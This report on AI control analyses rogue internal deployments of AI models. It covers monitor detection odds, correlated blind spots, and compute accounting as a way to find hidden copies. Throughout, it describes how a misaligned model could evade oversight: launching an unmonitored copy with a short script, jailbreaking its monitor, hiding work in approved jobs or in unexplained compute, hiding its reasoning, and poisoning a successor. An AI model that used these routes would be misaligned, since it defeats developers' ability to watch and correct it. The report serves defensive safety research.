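# Preventing Rogue Internal Deployments of AI Systems: How Feasible It Is and How It Compares with Other Ways to Prevent Catastrophe

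## What a rogue internal deployment is

A rogue internal deployment is an AI model running on its developer's own computers without the safety measures that are supposed to apply to it. For example, a company that builds large AI models might use one of its AI agents to speed up a research experiment. The agent can write and run code on the company's machines, and a second model reads everything it does and alerts a person when something looks wrong. While working, the agent uses a plain script to start another copy of the model. The script isn't connected to the monitoring model, and nobody at the company knows the copy exists. The copy keeps working on company hardware with whatever instructions the script passes to it.

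At this point, nothing has left the company's machines and nobody has been harmed. Even so, some researchers think preventing rogue internal deployments should be the first priority in defending against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims or uses methods that its developer did not intend and would reject.

### Models, weights and agents

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips called accelerators and uses them to turn input text into output, one fragment of a word at a time. Many copies of the same model can run at once. On its own, a running model only produces output. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out many steps of a task. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, reads the model's output, executes any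 commands in it, such as opening a file or starting an experiment, and returns the results to the model as new input.

Much of what constrains an agent is in that surrounding software, including the log of the agent's actions, the monitor that reads the log and the rules about which files the agent may open. Training also shapes how a model tends to behave, and a second copy of the weights has the same tendencies. But someone who can read the weights and has a few accelerators can run the model in a different program without the log, the monitor or the rules.

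Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, restricts the term to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes released models that staff use with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. The broader definition fits this subject better because a model can still run unmonitored inside the company after its release.

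Developers do usually use their newest models internally before releasing them, though. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, according to Delaney and colleagues, and Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues add that internal models often have access to systems that customers don't, including training infrastructure, security controls and the model weights.

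Leading AI developers now rely heavily on agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation as of mid-August. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and agents there run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

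An episode at Anthropic shows how much access an AI agent can have. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text for context and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, and found the faulty flag in about two hours. The company said this usually takes two to three days. An agent given that much access for authorized work is also well placed to start something its employer does not want.

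People still direct most of this work. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that people still set research priorities. By November its agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by the news site TechRadar. The figures come from the companies, and outsiders can check them only in part. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evidence that agents are doing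 more research is much stronger than the evidence for exactly how much they now do.

### Two kinds of catastrophe

Buck Shlegeris introduced the term "rogue deployment" in June 2024, in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. Redwood is a nonprofit that works on control, or measures designed to prevent catastrophe even if a model is misaligned and tries to get round them. Shlegeris defined a rogue deployment as "a deployment of your model where the safety measures are absent". The safety measures are whatever the developer applies to every deployment of the model, including those that only its staff use, to prevent safety problems. Examples include monitoring by a weaker but more trusted model and security that keeps the weights from leaving the data centre.

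The definition was meant to sort catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. Shlegeris uses "catastrophe" only for end results that nobody should accept even once, such as a war or an AI amassing power, and does not count an AI's escape from its data centre as a catastrophe in itself. In catastrophes that involve a rogue deployment, something would first go wrong while the safety measures were still in place, letting a copy of the model run without them, and that copy would then cause the disaster. Other catastrophes would happen with every safety measure in place throughout, because the measures failed to reveal or prevent what was going on. For example, a model might introduce small, carefully chosen errors into intelligence analyses until a government entered a foolish war, or spoil safety research so that its developer came to trust a model it should not.

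To show that its model is safe to use, a developer therefore has to establish that, while its safety measures are in place, the model will not directly cause a catastrophe and no rogue deployment will begin. People tend to make the security team responsible for preventing rogue deployments and leave the rest to the safety team, which Shlegeris thinks is a mistake. If the agents writing a company's code were plotting against it, their best strategy would quite likely involve a rogue deployment, because without control measures their work would probably give them the access they need to start one.

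A rogue deployment can be external or internal. In an external one, someone copies the model's weights out of the data centre (weight exfiltration, or self-exfiltration if the model does it) and runs them on hardware the developer does not control, where further training can undo the safety training. In an internal one, the weights stay in the data centre and the copy runs on the developer's own machines. Shlegeris called the internal kind underrated and suggested that it might be much harder to prevent, because a cap on how much data may leave a data centre could stop a theft of weights but has no effect on a copy that stays inside. However, the developer knows where the machines are and can turn them all off as a last resort.

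### Who could start one

In the opening example, the model itself starts the rogue deployment. An agent that does AI development on a computer holding its own weights can use the computing power already assigned to it to run a second, unmonitored agent. This doesn't require breaking into anything, and it may take little work.

Employees could do the same. Shlegeris mentions staff who misuse a model for personal gain or fanatical terrorism, and senior leaders who use it in a power struggle with colleagues, competitors, regulators or governments. Others might skip or override a safety step out of laziness or incompetence. An employee might also sincerely believe that an unmonitored run would be good for the world, and make a persuasive case for it to colleagues. That could be harder to guard against than malice, since the people who ought to object may end up agreeing. A careless employee can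 also set up an unmonitored copy of a misaligned model, which the model would otherwise have had to start itself.

Outside hackers can also create a rogue internal deployment. If they get into a company's systems but cannot get the weights out, they can run the model on the company's own computers and control it remotely, which gives them most of the benefit of stealing it.

Not everyone includes hackers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which calls the event an "unauthorized internal deployment", attributes the potential harm from internal AI to misaligned agents or to people such as rogue employees. Delaney and colleagues exclude outsiders unless they collude with an insider, arguing that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing one already on the market. That argument is reasonable for theft, but it has little bearing on intruders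 who never try to take the weights.

How much it matters who starts a rogue deployment depends on the defence. A company can often stop an unauthorised copy from getting hold of weights and accelerators without knowing who is behind the attempt. Shlegeris guessed that guarding against rogue insiders and external attackers might mostly suffice against scheming AIs of roughly human ability too. His point was also about persuading companies, since those that doubt their models would ever plot against them may still pay for protection against spies.

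### From a few agents to a compromised data centre

Rogue internal deployments vary widely in size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a minimal rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". A few agents that nobody has recorded would qualify, even if they had no special permissions and would not last once anyone looked for them. METR distinguishes the ability to start a minimal deployment from the abilities to hide a large one from an active investigation and to keep it running while the company tries to shut it down.

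In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, Ryan Greenblatt describes the severe end of the range, where the rogue AI uses a large fraction of the company's computing power, for example 25%, and has gained permissions that let it tamper with any code running in the data centre, including experiments and training runs. Greenblatt argues that such an AI would have de facto control over the company's core operations. It could use the computing power to develop biological weapons, work on cyberattacks or do its own AI research, and it could use the permissions to sabotage the company's safety research and alter the techniques meant to keep later models from misbehaving.

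A rogue deployment's computing power and permissions can vary separately. A small deployment with wide permissions could corrupt an important training run, and a large one with narrow permissions could do a lot of research that nobody asked for. Greenblatt thinks the severe case is most plausible once AIs already run most AI research and people have lost track of what their machines are doing, but still calls the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear".

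A minimal rogue deployment matters partly because it might grow. Shlegeris gives the example of an agent that runs an unauthorised scaffold on computing power meant for a training job, for which the company had approved 100 accelerator-hours. Running the scaffold on ten accelerators for one hour would use a tenth of that allowance. Shlegeris thinks even this would let the agent take thousands of unrestricted actions in sequence, all aimed at finding a way to set up a longer-lived deployment. The definition leaves open whether an agent could actually turn a minimal deployment into a severe one.

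### Where the definition blurs

The difficulty with Shlegeris's definition is the word "absent". A safety measure can fail because its designers specified it badly or because someone got round it. Either way, the model acts without effective restraint, and it is not obvious why only some of these failures should count as rogue deployments. If the worry is that a model could freely take the many suspicious actions a catastrophe would require, then an authorised copy with a subverted safety measure looks about as bad as a new copy with no safety measures.

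Redwood's two accounts classify the jailbreaking of a monitor differently. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to disregard its restrictions. Suppose that a trusted model reads everything an agent does, and the agent finds wording that makes this monitor approve every transcript. Shlegeris lists this among the catastrophes without a rogue deployment. Greenblatt groups jailbreaks that fully bypass control measures with rogue deployments, as violations of "internal security invariants", which are properties that a company must maintain at all times, such as having a monitor watch every agent. The group also includes copies that run with some measures missing or weakened, and large undeclared training runs.

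A useful test for a rogue deployment is whether the model is running in a system that the company designed. The agent with the jailbroken monitor is, so it is not a rogue deployment, although its monitor is an inadequate safety measure. The company knows that the agent exists, can still stop it by the usual means, and has its transcripts, which a person or a better monitor can reread later. The copy in the opening example runs in a system that nobody at the company designed, and it leaves no transcript. A better monitor might well solve the problem of the jailbreak, but it would do nothing about a copy whose output never reaches it.

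The objection still has some force. Words that fool a monitor once will probably fool it again, so reviewing a thousand actions may give no better chance of catching misconduct than reviewing one. A company could prevent every rogue deployment and still miss a long run of misconduct by agents it was nominally monitoring.

In this report, a rogue internal deployment is a copy of a model that runs on its developer's own computers and is not covered by the developer's safety measures. A copy that is covered doesn't meet the definition, even if the measures fail to catch something it does. An agent that disables one measure while the others keep working is a borderline case. It falls within Greenblatt's broader cluster, and a company would want to catch it for much the same reasons.

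## Why the first step may be easier than the catastrophe

Shlegeris worries about rogue deployments mainly because starting one may be much easier than amassing enough power to threaten a government, which is hard even for a very capable model. On a machine that already holds the model's weights, a short script may be enough to start an unmonitored copy. A misaligned AI could therefore start the copy while its developer was watching, and the copy could then work on amassing power unobserved.

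### The argument

Shlegeris's 2024 essay for Redwood Research contains an argument with four premises:

1. Causing a catastrophe takes a great deal of work, either a few actions far beyond human ability or a large number of more ordinary ones.
2. A model that is not far more creative and intelligent than people has to take the large number, and while safety measures are working, every action gives the developer a chance to catch it.
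3. Starting a rogue deployment takes very little work, so the developer gets few chances to catch it.
4. Once a rogue deployment is running, most of those chances disappear, and the AI can take the many remaining actions much more freely.

If all four are true, preventing the first step protects against much of what could follow. The developer doesn't need to predict whether a misaligned model would go on to design a weapon, build up wealth or gain influence over millions of people. Each of those projects would take a long time and would be much easier without monitoring.

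Shlegeris had made part of this case earlier, in *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter*. Root access is full administrative control of a computer. He argued that an AI might take away much of people's control by making a few small changes, though he did not claim that it could take over the world in a few actions. The AI would still have to become strong enough to defend its data centre and overcome human opposition, but it could do this slowly if it kept people from knowing what was happening inside. Because nearly all the work of a takeover would remain after a rogue deployment, the later essay calls the deployment an "instrumental" catastrophe, an event that makes the real disaster likely and much harder to prevent.

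How easy it is to start a rogue internal deployment depends on the AI's access. Shlegeris estimated that "twenty lines of simple Python code" might be enough for a dangerous one, if the AI has access to the weights and is working in an ordinary programming environment. An agent that can reach the model only through a service that accepts and returns text can't write that script, because it never touches the weights. Shlegeris accepts this, and says that whether rogue internal deployment is a problem at all depends on what access the AIs need for their work. A company's own systems therefore largely determine how hard it is to start a rogue deployment, while the difficulty of causing a catastrophe is mostly outside the company's control.

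The deployment that is easy to start is also small, and might last only until someone looked at the machine. The argument therefore requires a way to get from a small deployment to a large one. Greenblatt thinks that secretly running a large one would take roughly the autonomy needed to automate large parts of AI research. Shlegeris plausibly suggests, but does not demonstrate, that a small deployment could look for ways to set up a longer-lived one.

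### Counting the chances of detection

Some invented numbers show why the length of a plan matters. Suppose that a monitor catches each suspicious action with probability p, and that catching or missing one action has no effect on its chances with the next. It misses a single action with probability 1 − p and misses all n actions with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that it catches at least one is therefore

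1 − (1 − p)^n

A monitor that catches only 1% of suspicious actions has about a 10% chance of catching at least one in a plan with ten such actions. The chance rises to 63% with 100 actions and 99% with 500. On average, the first catch would come at the hundredth action, a fifth of the way through the 500-action plan.

If the AI instead uses the first five of its 500 actions to start an unmonitored copy, and the copy takes the other 495, the monitor checks only five actions and the probability of a catch falls from 99% to about 5%. The monitor is as good as before and the catastrophe takes as much work, but nearly all of that work is now unmonitored.

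The formula also gives the share of suspicious actions a monitor must catch for each task. It needs to catch only about 0.6% to have a 95% chance of detecting the 500-action plan, but about 45% to have the same chance of detecting at least one of the five actions that start the copy.

However, these figures don't account for some suspicious actions being easier to detect than others. A script that loads a model's weights outside the approved software is short but distinctive, and a monitor built to look for it might catch it far more often than it would catch a leading question about biology. If a monitor caught that script 95% of the time, it would matter much less that the developer had few chances to catch the AI. A rogue deployment can therefore be easy to start without being hard to detect, but the developer must be good at detecting a few particular actions because it can't count on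 the AI revealing itself later.

Shlegeris was not confident that simple monitoring would be enough. Shlegeris thought it would be very hard to rule out rogue internal deployments if AIs had full access to the weights and plenty of computing power, and the main safeguard was a weaker trusted model reading their transcripts. The essay leaves open how much it would cost a company to monitor all internal use closely enough.

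Detection also helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Greenblatt expects AIs to be fast and well coordinated, and thinks they may outpace the people checking on them. If a group of agents could take all 500 actions in ten minutes, an alert at the hundredth would leave eight minutes to respond, so a person who read it the next morning would be too late.

### Shared blind spots

The calculation depends heavily on the monitor's misses being independent. The same monitor usually reads every action, so whatever makes it miss one may make it miss the others.

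Consider three monitors that each catch 1% of suspicious actions on average. One misses independently, as above. Another can't recognise anything wrong in half of all plans, but catches 2% of the suspicious actions in the other half. The last is blind to 99% of plans and catches everything in the remaining 1%. Their chances of catching at least one action are very different:

| Suspicious actions in the plan | Independent misses | Blind to half of plans | Blind to 99% of plans |
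|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% | 1% |

With a shared blind spot, extra actions soon stop raising the chance of detection. A monitor that is blind to half of all plans has at most a 50% chance of catching a plan, however long the plan is. In the table, this monitor and the one with independent misses perform almost identically on plans of ten actions. A developer who tested only on short episodes could not tell which monitor it had, and might expect a 99% chance of catching a long plan when the actual chance was 50%.

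Joe Collman, a researcher who commented on the essay, found the distinction helpful but cautioned that a catastrophe without a rogue deployment might not take many actions. The discussion that followed raised the problem that some strategies make a monitor's misses correlated; a rogue deployment is one, and there are probably others.

Starting a rogue deployment is an extreme case of correlated failure, because a single event lets every later action escape monitoring. A jailbreak that works on the monitor every time is another case, and preventing rogue deployments would not make it less dangerous.

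### Catastrophes that use an insider's position

Another commenter on the essay set out an argument that, if correct, would make preventing rogue deployments close to sufficient for preventing catastrophe. The commenter's argument is that a catastrophe requires a very large amount of intellectual labour, or labour of very high quality, perhaps beyond what people can do. AIs must do that labour either in scaffolds the developer has approved or in rogue deployments, so a rogue deployment is the only route to catastrophe that is easy by default. The developer is therefore safe if it rules out both rogue deployments and very difficult malicious work inside its approved scaffolds.

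The commenter thought this held for most catastrophes an outsider could attempt, such as ordering the proteins for an engineered pandemic. These are presumably hard to bring about, because malicious people exist and do not regularly cause them.

But that evidence comes from people who had no position inside an AI company. A model that writes the company's code, prepares its training data and helps plan its safety research has opportunities that no terrorist has had. It could leave a weakness in the code that later lets someone turn off or misconfigure safety training. It could corrupt a dataset, although the commenter was unsure whether an insider's access would help much with that. It could also propose a flawed plan for aligning the next model and defend it against criticism.

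In the commenter's main example, an AI plants a hidden flaw in its successor. The successor runs only in authorised scaffolds, so there is no rogue deployment. The company trusts the successor because it believes the model is aligned, and has not tried to show that it would be safe even if misaligned. The planted flaw makes that belief false. The earlier AI thus causes a catastrophe while leaving most of the difficult work to a more capable model. The commenter saw no clear general reason to think that corrupting a successor is also fundamentally hard.

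A reply correctly noted that Shlegeris had never claimed that preventing rogue deployments would make a developer safe, and that the distinction was useful without that claim. The essay itself discusses AIs that sabotage safety research while fully monitored. Still, the commenter's objection limits what the argument can support. The argument is a good reason to rank rogue deployments high among threats, but a weak reason to neglect what monitored agents do to later models.

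The two problems can also combine. Greenblatt notes that sabotaged security work makes security failures more likely. An agent whose job includes writing monitoring software might introduce a flaw that a different agent uses months later to start a rogue deployment. The first step would still take few actions, but the crucial one, introducing the flaw, would look like a programming mistake.

### A few damaging actions

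Shlegeris acknowledged that the central claim about effort could be wrong if an AI can cause a catastrophe in very few actions without starting a rogue deployment. That would be likely only if AIs were much better at causing catastrophes than at other things, and Shlegeris knew of no compelling reason to expect this. The best candidate for such a catastrophe was corrupting the training of a successor, for example with poisoned data, which was also the commenter's worry.

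A developer may have more chances to catch a harmful action than the number of actions suggests. A reader of Greenblatt's essay on prioritising threats pointed out that an AI could quickly produce a harmful batch of training data, but the company would have until the next training run to find it. Developers may likewise have time to find dangerously insecure code that rarely runs. In these cases, the chance of catching the problem depends on how many times someone inspects the output before it does damage. But repeated inspections help only so much, because ten reviews by the same method will tend to miss the same flaw.

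Greenblatt agrees that sabotaging a critical output could take few actions but thinks it should be fairly easy to identify these rare outputs and review them more closely. A rogue deployment is harder to guard against in this way, because an AI could start one during routine work. Greenblatt's other possible exception is using AIs in highly sensitive and extremely urgent operations, such as fighting a war with AI-controlled robots or carrying out cyberattacks in real time. Greenblatt expects such uses to be a small fraction of all AI use, if they happen at all.

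The claim that critical outputs are easy to identify is the weaker part of this reply. It holds up well for outputs like the final dataset for a training run, but less well for the thousands of smaller changes that agents make to the software that prepares the data, runs the training and tests the result, any of which might matter.

### Harm that monitors cannot see

In other exceptions, the AI still takes many actions, but each one is very hard to catch. Shlegeris gives the example of a model that many people use as a companion and slowly shifts public opinion. The developer might read some of the conversations and find nothing wrong, because the bias in each is so slight.

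Suppose a reviewer had a one in 100,000 chance of recognising the bias in any given reply. Even if misses were independent, reviewers would have to check about 460,000 biased replies to have a 99% chance of noticing it at least once. If no single reply contains anything a reviewer could object to, the chance of detection is zero however many replies are reviewed. The developer would then have to compare large numbers of replies to find the pattern, which is a different kind of monitoring from checking actions one at a time.

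A model might also conceal its reasoning through steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside text that looks innocent. Shlegeris considers the possibility that models could do most of the intellectual labour for a catastrophe this way in front of their monitors. This would weaken the claim that an approved scaffold exposes the work. The plan would still have to produce visible commands, messages or purchases at some point, but an AI that could plan in secret could choose actions that looked harmless, and might need fewer of them.

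Greenblatt's relative optimism about monitored agents depends on this not happening. Greenblatt thinks that if AIs are reasonably monitored and do not produce hidden intellectual labour, it should be easy to catch them engaging in terrorism or unauthorised hacking, and is not very worried about the subtle influence that might go undetected.

Finally, if a company promises its customers strict privacy, attackers could refine a jailbreak over many attempts without anyone at the company seeing the failures. Shlegeris suggests that governments might have to forbid such promises for models capable of causing catastrophes, or that companies might have to check their customers' identities strictly. This problem is much smaller inside an AI company, which can monitor its own agents without breaking a privacy promise.

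### Models far more capable than people

Shlegeris limited the argument to AIs that are "not wildly more creative and intelligent than humans", and expected this to include the first models powerful enough to transform society. For a much more capable model, causing a catastrophe directly could take no more effort than starting a rogue deployment. If the AI could cause a catastrophe in three actions, a monitor that caught 1% of suspicious actions would have about a 3% chance of stopping it, and the AI would gain little by starting a rogue deployment first. The monitor would probably also catch a smaller share of this AI's actions than of a less capable model's, because people and weaker models would struggle to understand what the AI was doing.

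Rogue deployments could still matter just as much in absolute terms. Greenblatt is more confident that they will be possible once AIs are wildly superhuman, at least if the defences are not superhuman too. A company with such a model would face a greater danger of rogue deployments, but it could no longer assume that preventing them would force the AI to follow a long and visible plan.

### What models could do in late 2026

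Whether current models fit the argument depends partly on how much they can do on their own. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon on software tasks rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

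METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

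Models with longer horizons are better at completing long plans, which would include harmful ones, but they do not necessarily need fewer actions. A week of expert work still takes a long series of commands, and an approved scaffold can record each one even if the model finishes in an afternoon. The premise that a catastrophe takes many actions is therefore no less true, but it is less reassuring than it was when models usually failed to stay on task for more than an hour.

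Writing a twenty-line script, by contrast, has been well within models' ability for some time. Udinmwen reported that the agents at OpenAI failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which suggests that they would struggle to build and maintain advanced software for running a large model. But a small rogue deployment could use the company's existing software. In late 2026 the best models can probably start one if their access allows it, but it is much less clear that they could do everything a catastrophe would require. Shlegeris's argument is strongest for models in this range of ability.

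Models remain weaker at work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Finding a very short route to catastrophe would probably take excellent judgment with no practice or automatic feedback, so these results somewhat support the view that current models would need many steps. The support is indirect, because designing an evaluation is very different from planning a catastrophe.

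Work inside companies also looks harder for models than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks that models complete with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real work followed the same curve with a delay, a factor of 33 would be about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

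The assumption that models are not far beyond human ability may soon stop being true. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach tasks that take an expert a full working year in the summer of 2028. Those tasks might still require thousands of visible actions, but a developer could not infer that from how its models performed in 2026.

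## How much compute it could take, and whether accounting would reveal it

Rogue deployments could range from a few unmonitored agents on a few chips to an AI that controls a data centre. How much harm one could do depends mostly on how much of the company's compute, or computing capacity, it uses and which permissions it holds. Compute limits how much work the AI can do, while permissions limit what it can read, change or switch off.

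### From ten chips to a quarter of the company

Shlegeris's small case uses ten accelerators for one hour, taken from the allowance the company had approved for a training job. Suppose one running copy of the model needs eight accelerators and can serve 20 agents at once, though real figures vary widely with the model and hardware. Ten accelerators could then run one copy, supporting 20 agents for an hour. That might be enough time for the agents to look for a way to keep running, but it is too little compute for serious AI research.

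In the severe case from Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay, the AI secretly has about a quarter of the company's compute and can tamper with any other job. At a company with 200,000 accelerators, it would have 50,000. On the same assumptions, it could run 125,000 agents and would use ten accelerator-hours in less than a second.

The compute would let the AI pursue its own projects, such as weapons or AI research, and the permissions would let it interfere with the company's work. If safety researchers were testing whether a new training method made models more honest, the AI could change the results so that a useless method appeared to work. It could also remove a working method from the code that trains the next model. Greenblatt points out that the AI could use some of its stolen compute to get better at this interference, and might eventually spoil all of the company's alignment research.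 Greenblatt calls an undetected deployment of this severity "nearly as bad of a problem as is possible".

Without the permissions, the same 50,000 accelerators would still be very dangerous, but the company could trust its experiments and its records of what its machines were doing. An AI that can alter any job may also be able to alter the software that counts the jobs, so the company needs some measurements that its agents cannot change, such as power meter readings and network logs kept on separate systems.

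### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting means checking what every accelerator is doing, and for whom. The developer starts by listing every accelerator it can use. This list is hard to make because some developers rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so what they use differs from what they own, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes. The list has to cover rented machines, idle machines and clusters that only one team uses. A rogue deployment on any machine left off the list will escape all the later checks. Renting does have an advantage, because the cloud company keeps its own records, which an agent inside the developer would probably find harder to alter.

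Next, the company matches each running job to an approved purpose and a named owner. Large clusters usually have a scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on which machines, and the company can set it to refuse any job that lacks this information. A job without an owner is suspicious whatever its size, so this check can catch small deployments as well as large ones. But it only catches deployments that run as separate jobs, and in Shlegeris's small case the agent works inside a job that already has an owner and a purpose.

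The company then compares expected use with measured use. If a team planned for an experiment to take 1,000 accelerator-hours and the machines recorded 1,300, the company needs to account for the other 300. Power draw and network traffic can also help show what type of work a job is doing. Training a large model keeps thousands of accelerators exchanging data in step, while running a finished model to answer requests usually produces a more irregular load. These measurements might expose a big training run declared as something else. They would be less useful against rogue agents, whose load would look much like that of the many authorised agents.

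Finally, somebody investigates the remainder. Most of it will have innocent causes, such as crashed jobs that still hold their machines, restarts after hardware faults, and unrecorded tests. The investigator asks each job's owner about it, reads the running code, and stops the job if nobody can account for it.

Anthropic does at least some of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three measures, one of which is compute allocation. The company tallied its own compute use for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, partly to see how much went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. Sorting a week's compute into broad purposes requires reasonable records of a company's jobs, but not checks that each job did only what its owner said it would.

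### What it would reveal at a company with 200,000 accelerators

If the company with 200,000 accelerators can normally explain 98% of their use, the unexplained 2% equals 4,000 accelerators running all day. The 2% is only illustrative, and a well-run cluster might leave much less unexplained. The table shows how much several rogue deployments would add to the unexplained use.

| Size of the rogue deployment | Share of one day's capacity | Total unexplained use that day |
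|---|---|---|
| 10 accelerators for one hour | 0.0002% | 2.0002% |
| 10 accelerators all day | 0.005% | 2.005% |
| 400 accelerators all day | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 4,000 accelerators all day | 2% | 4% |
| 50,000 accelerators all day | 25% | 27% |

If the records haven't been falsified, anyone checking them would notice the 50,000 accelerators. Finding the ten accelerators this way would be practically impossible, because a single crashed job could easily waste more compute than they use.

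Whether accounting would reveal a deployment of a size in between depends on how steady the unexplained 2% is. If it is 4,000 accelerators nearly every day, an extra 1,000 will stand out. If the company knows only that the figure is usually below 4,000, a rogue deployment could use thousands of accelerators without making the total look unusual. On the earlier assumptions, 4,000 accelerators could run 10,000 agents, so a deployment small enough to fit within the unexplained 2% could still do a great deal of harm.

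The company can detect smaller increases by averaging over more days. Suppose the unexplained figure averages 4,000 accelerators and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1,000. On a single day, an extra 1,000 accelerators would be within normal variation. Over 30 days, though, the standard deviation of the average would fall to about 180, and an increase of 1,000 would be more than five times that. Averaging would not help with very small deployments, since ten accelerators running continuously would take almost 250 years to stand out by three standard deviations.

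This arithmetic assumes that the daily errors are independent and that the normal level stays constant, but the normal level will change at a company that is rapidly adopting agents. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued researchers' use of agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Doubling every month means growing by about 18% a week. If authorised agents used 20,000 of the 200,000 accelerators and their compute grew at that rate, a week-old forecast would be too low by about 3,500 accelerators, which is nearly as many as all the company's normal unexplained use. A rogue deployment that grew at the same time could be mistaken for rising demand.

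Usage also varies a lot between individual users. Udinmwen reported that some OpenAI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, this would pay for about 320 accelerators running around the clock, though the price of using a model covers more than hardware. Ten more accelerators would add about 3% to that bill, which would be hard to notice.

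Small diversions of compute are much easier to see in the records of individual jobs than in company totals. Ten accelerator-hours are 0.0002% of the company's daily compute but a tenth of a 100-hour training job. However, experiments often miss their estimates by a tenth. If the company ran 20,000 jobs a day and 5% of them overran by that much for innocent reasons, it would have 1,000 overruns to investigate every day. At 15 minutes each, that would take more than 30 people working full time. They might still find nothing, because rogue agents could use the ten spare hours in a training job that needed only 90 of its 100, and the job's total would match its estimate.

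A company like this one should therefore be able to find a deployment that uses tens of thousands of accelerators, and would probably find one that uses several thousand for weeks. It might find one that uses a few hundred if they run as a separate job or take an obviously excessive share of somebody's allowance. It cannot rely on accounting to find ten accelerators inside an approved job. To stop a deployment that small, it has to keep agents from loading the weights in an unapproved program, or monitor what the agents do.

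### Whether anyone would miss the compute

A company could also discover that its compute is being diverted from a rise in power use or delays in its own work. If a rogue AI ran on idle machines, they would draw more power. At about a kilowatt each, 50,000 accelerators need around 50 megawatts. If it took machines from other jobs, power use might barely change, but those jobs would slow down or wait longer to start, and the teams running them would probably complain.

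The teams have good reason to care. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research as a combination of labour, which comes up with ideas and writes the code to test them, and compute, which runs the tests. Researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. One version of this model, which Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt, is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

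If a company lost a quarter of its research compute but none of its labour, then under the formula its progress would slow to about 88% of its former rate (0.75^0.45). If it also lost a quarter of its labour, because its authorised agents run on the same chips, progress would slow to 75%. A rogue AI with that quarter of the compute and labour could do its own research a third as fast as the rest of the company.

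A slowdown of 12% to 25% would hurt a company but might be hard to recognise. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that their estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. A company whose rate of progress is doubling could lose a quarter of its research compute and still be moving faster than it was last year, so managers who looked only at results could easily miss the theft. Staff waiting for accelerators would be more likely to notice, as long as the ones waiting are still people rather than AI systems.

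### Anthropic's rating of compute monitoring

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed how its Mythos Preview model might cause serious harm from inside the company, including by starting a persistent rogue internal deployment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists "broad-based compute-use monitoring" among the safeguards against this, but rates it only a "weak mitigating factor". It counts the monitoring as a safeguard because compute suitable for running models is extremely valuable, and many people at Anthropic do work that could lead them to notice and investigate unwanted use of accelerators.

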